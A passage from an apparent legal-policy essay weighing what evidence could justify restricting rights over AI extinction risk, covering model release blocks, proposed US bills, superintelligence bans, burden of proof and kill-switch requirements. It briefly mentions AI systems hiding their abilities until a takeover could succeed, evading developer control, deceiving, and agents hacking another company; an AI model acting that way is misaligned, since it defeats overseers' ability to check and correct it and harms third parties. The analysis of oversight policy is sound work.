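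The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It applied only to foreigners, as the British detention law did, although an American could have used the same jailbreak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but covered foreign nationals from every country. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. If those models offered an attacker the same help, withdrawing Fable did little to reduce the danger.

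About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" and let companies and government agencies use Mythos again (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the letter lifting the controls contained no criteria for reimposing them and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

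The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would give this power a clearer basis. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A decision to block a model would then be supported by test results. However, the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. During those months, officials could halt a model without most of the system for judging it in place.

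In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe the emergency power as one for "a serious and immediate danger". *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary from the trade blog Bureau of AI, objects that officials would have to decide under pressure what evidence meets that description.

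Anthropic's draft bill has a more definite trigger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The trigger specifies the size of the harm but not how probable it must be. It also seems to exclude slow dangers. An official could block a model that might help someone poison sixty people next month, but perhaps not one that raised the chance of extinction in 2060 by a percentage point.

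*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the bill after such criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Banning superintelligence

A ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would restrict far more people for far longer. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason magazine reported that it would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*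 that senators saw little prospect of a vote that month.

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe what a worldwide ban might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some models released in 2025 already exceeded. Anyone training a model with more than a hundredth of that amount would need approval. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored building. The coalition would also prohibit some research and interview people to check that they weren't doing it. The ban might last for decades.

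Researchers would lose some freedom of inquiry and expression, and chip owners would lose some privacy and some control of their property. Patients might wait longer for treatments that more advanced AI could have found, although Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI.

Whether a ban would help depends on which countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. Suppose a worldwide ban has a one in five chance of holding and would halve the risk if it did, so that on average it removes a tenth of the risk. That would prevent 80 million expected deaths if the risk is 10%, and about 3 million if it is 0.38%. If the ban also caused 10 million deaths by delaying medicines, it would be worthwhile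 only on the higher forecast. An American ban that removed a hundredth of the risk would prevent at most 8 million expected deaths, so it would have to cause fewer deaths than that to be worthwhile even on the higher forecast.

The state would also have to show that no less restrictive measure would be enough. One possible alternative comes from the draft SAFE AI Act, which would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast models' abilities grow and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues note that the centre could use these powers to stop companies from fully automating AI research. Limiting the growth of models' abilities would still restrict developers, but it wouldn't close off the whole field.

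Scher and colleagues argue that accepting a 10% chance of extinction is inconsistent with how governments treat other risks. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison supports strict rules for AI, but it gives less support to a ban. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and governments license reactors without forbidding research in nuclear physics.

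### Making developers prove safety

In October 2025, researchers, public figures and members of the public began signing the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do the work "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported going ahead. This would shift the burden of proof from the state, which must prove the danger under human rights law, to developers, who would have to prove safety. The ban would therefore stay in place as long as experts disagreed.

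On the strictest reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, informed sceptics can veto a restriction by rejecting the estimates behind it. The Statement would let worried experts veto development in much the same way. Under either rule, one camp can get what it wants by keeping its current view, and the 2023 adversarial collaboration suggests that neither camp will change its mind soon.

Like Hungary in the Danube case, developers might also find the proof impossible to get, because they may be unable to show that people can control a superintelligence until someone has built one. The Statement also does not define "safely", and even if every expert accepted the 2023 sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, the expected deaths would still number nearly ten million.

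Reversing the burden of proof is normal for many products. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and few people think this violates the company's rights. The company has the data and makes the profit, while patients suffer if it is wrong. Much the same is true of AI developers, which is a good reason to require them to test a model before releasing it. Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a powerful system is widely used. The rival MONITOR Act would require government approval before release.

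But a drug company may do research before it has proved anything, whereas a ban on AI development would stop some of the research that could show whether a system is safe. The reversal of the burden of proof is also hard to defend for speech, because nobody has to prove that a pamphlet is harmless before printing it.

A state could divide the burden of proof instead. It would first have to show, from tests or incidents, that a type of system can do serious harm. A developer who wanted to release such a system would then have to show that its safeguards worked. The burden shifted in much this way in the hormones case.

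### Heritable enhancement of intelligence

Some people who fear AI hope that more intelligent people could learn to control it. Parents might select embryos by their genes, or scientists might edit those genes, and the children might grow up to solve problems that today's researchers can't. The science is at an early stage. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Intelligence would be much harder to edit for than HIV resistance, because it depends on thousands of genetic differences with tiny effects.

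Here the main right belongs to the future child, who cannot consent to a change that may cause illness and will pass to any descendants. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off choices they will want to make later. Someone whose parents had her genes altered so that she could work on AI safety might feel that they had chosen her career. Parents also push children towards careers by ordinary means, but she could reject that pressure more easily than an edit to her genes.

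It also matters whether parents select an embryo or edit one. If they choose one embryo over another, the child could not have existed otherwise, so it is hard to say that their choice wronged her. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It doesn't protect editing in the same way, because an edited child might have existed without the edit and been healthier. Third parties can also object, because other children might have to compete with enhanced classmates and their parents might feel forced to take the same risks.

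Even if the danger from AI is real, enhancement may come too late to reduce it, because a child born in 2030 would not turn 25 until 2055. Forecasters who see the most danger also often expect it soonest. Suppose the forecaster who puts the risk at 10% expects three-quarters of it before 2055, while the one who puts it at 0.38% expects three-quarters of it afterwards. The risk that enhanced adults could still reduce is then 2.5% on the first forecast and about 0.29% on the second, so a 26-fold disagreement shrinks to less than ninefold.

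A long ban on superintelligence would give the enhanced children that time, but it would also remove some of the danger that was the reason for enhancing them. Some of the children might work on making AI more powerful rather than safer, so enhancement could increase the risk.

The 1997 European convention on human rights and biomedicine forbids interventions that aim to change the genes of a person's descendants. It allows states to restrict some of its protections for public safety, but not this one, so no estimate of AI risk, however well supported, would make heritable editing lawful in the states that have joined it. Elsewhere, a government that forbids enhancement has to justify restricting parents' reproductive freedom. The risk from AI could be a reason to relax such a ban, though a weak one while nobody can show that enhancement would reduce the risk, and it would be a far weaker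 reason to compel anyone to use enhancement.

### Can a contested estimate ever be enough?

One view is that no contested forecast can justify overriding a right. A company can rebut a test result by showing that the tester made a mistake, but it can't easily rebut an expert's hunch. Experts' estimates also vary so widely that a government could find support for almost any policy by choosing which expert to consult.

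The opposing view is that a standard is defective if no slow-building danger could meet it in time. A good standard should let a state act on more of the real dangers than of the false ones. A rule that requires disaster to be close or certain bars action on both until the last moment. That delay may be tolerable for a polluted river, which a government can often clean up afterwards, but not for extinction if the proof arrives only after prevention has become impossible.

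Climate cases show that courts can accept evidence of a slow danger. But scientists can measure the effects of warming decades before the worst harm, and the danger from AI might not be measurable so early. Some safety researchers fear that a system capable of seizing power would hide its abilities until it was likely to succeed. If they are right, clear proof could come too late. Yet if the absence of warning signs counted as evidence of a hidden danger, nobody could ever show that an AI system was safe.

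A fairer test for slow dangers would be how soon the last good chance to prevent the harm will pass. For a model that anyone will be able to download, that chance ends at publication. Under this test, a state could delay publication for a few weeks of tests even if any disaster was years away, but it would still need evidence that this model might be dangerous. Officials could abuse the test by announcing a last chance whenever they liked, so they should also have to prove that the chance is about to pass. This is easy to show for publication, which is plainly irreversible, but a claim that the AI race will be unstoppable by next year is itself a contested forecast.

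### A standard that rises with the intrusion

The Knight Institute's sliding scale requires more justification for more extraordinary measures, so the answer can differ from one restriction to another. Such a scale has to account for both gravity and permanence. A week of house arrest is a more serious intrusion than an entry in a register, but the entry may last for life. A heritable genetic edit is both serious and permanent, so it needs very strong evidence.

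The scale could also determine which forecast a government may use. A duty to report incidents might only need to be worthwhile on one estimate from a qualified and respected source, as in the hormones case. A power to delay a release might have to be worthwhile on an average of the estimates, and a ban lasting decades even on a low one. With forecasts of 0.38% and 10%, whose simple average is 5.2%, a measure with a decision threshold of 2% would pass on the high forecast and the average but fail on the low one.

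This rule needs a limit on what counts as a low estimate, because some forecasters in the tournament put the risk at one in a million. A government might use only the middle half of the estimates. It would then have to choose a panel of forecasters, and that choice could decide the result.

Another objection is that the rule counts a restriction's severity twice, because a more harmful restriction already has a higher decision threshold. Counting it twice would be hard to defend if officials made only honest, random mistakes. But officials gain power from severe measures and may understate the harm, which is a reason to demand a margin of safety. The margin should be smaller where an independent body checks the officials' figures.

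Judges may prefer a few fixed levels of proof to a continuous scale. American courts already use three standards of proof. Fixed levels let developers predict what the government must show, and they give officials less room to adjust the standard to suit a case.

### Expiry dates and duties to find out

An order to delay a model's release could lapse after 60 days unless the government produces new evidence. This would limit the harm of a mistaken order and give the government a reason to run the tests quickly. An expiry date is less useful for a ban on superintelligence. If companies kept buying chips during the ban, the danger could return all at once when it lapsed. A regular vote on renewing the ban might be safer than automatic expiry, though a legislature could renew it out of habit. Neither an expiry date nor a regular vote would help with a heritable edit.

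Reviewers also need to know what rules the government is applying. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had still not published its framework for reviewing AI models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, has sued to obtain information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A company that lost a decision under a secret framework would have trouble showing that officials had misapplied its standards, however good those standards might be.

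Duties to gather evidence restrict people much less than bans do. According to Bureau of AI, a revised bill called the FRONTIER Act would widen incident reporting to cover deception by models and add penalties relating to near misses. If the burden of reporting is small, it could be worthwhile even if the risk is only 0.38%. The reports would also add to the evidence, whether they raised or lowered estimates of the risk. A government could accept a similar duty to fund research that could show a restriction is unnecessary, and keep the restriction only while it does so.

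### A body that reports what scientists agree on

In climate cases, judges could rely on an assessment that governments had already accepted. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that AI has no equivalent. The International Scientific Report on AI, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, collects the existing evidence. It can report a consensus that scientists have already reached, but the experts do not try to build one. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to do that. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel on AI.

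Bommasani takes as a model the IPCC, whose authors seek agreement through repeated discussion rather than by voting. When they can't agree, they use standard terms for how likely something is, describe the rival interpretations and publish dissenting comments. A court could learn a lot from a report on AI written this way, even if it gave no agreed probability of extinction. Its authors might agree that current models can find serious flaws in software and that present safeguards often fail, but record their disagreement about whether a future system could kill everyone.

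NeurIPS has advantages for this work, including its size, with more than 16,000 people at its 2024 meeting. But it relies heavily on money from the AI industry, which has a stake in the conclusions. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this problem. Panel members' beliefs matter as well as their employers, since a panel drawn mostly from one movement, such as effective altruism, might agree too easily.

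An honest report could also make a restriction harder to defend. Many climate measures make sense throughout the IPCC's range for long-run warming. If an AI panel reported risk estimates from 0.38% to 10%, a government that had to justify a ban at every point in that range would probably fail. It could more easily justify testing and reporting requirements.

### Evidence that a court could test

Campaigners have begun to argue more from events than from probabilities. In September 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the US Senate for binding safety standards. Its letter (ARI, 2026) cites that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers, but gives no probability of extinction. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act followed an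 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company.

That bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Requiring a developer to keep a working switch restricts it much less than ordering it to use the switch, so the government should need less evidence for the requirement than for the order.

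Judges can examine an incident in ways they can't examine a forecast. Lawyers can question the engineers and read the logs, and each side's experts can try to reproduce what happened. An incident is also evidence about a particular developer, whereas a survey of experts doesn't measure how careful any one company is.

But incidents can't prove everything campaigners want them to. The coalition's letter says it "should now be clear" that the most advanced systems pose substantial catastrophic risks and plausibly existential ones, yet the OpenAI incident, for example, doesn't show that the agents could have survived a determined effort to stop them.

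The best evidence therefore depends on the measure it must justify. To justify blocking a model's release, a government could show that the model helps amateurs make a weapon and that models already on sale do not. To justify banning superintelligence, it would need something closer to a trend, such as repeated tests in which developers failed to control models more often as the models became more capable. The case for heritable enhancement mainly lacks evidence that the children would make the world safer, and no test of an AI system could provide that.

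Evidence like this could lead the forecasters to agree on what to do even if they still disagree about the risk. Suppose both agree that a series of failed control tests is three times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. After seeing the results, the forecaster at 0.38% should move to about 1.1%, and the one at 10% should move to 25%. Both would then support a restriction with a 1% threshold, even though the gap between their estimates would have grown from about 10 percentage points to 24.
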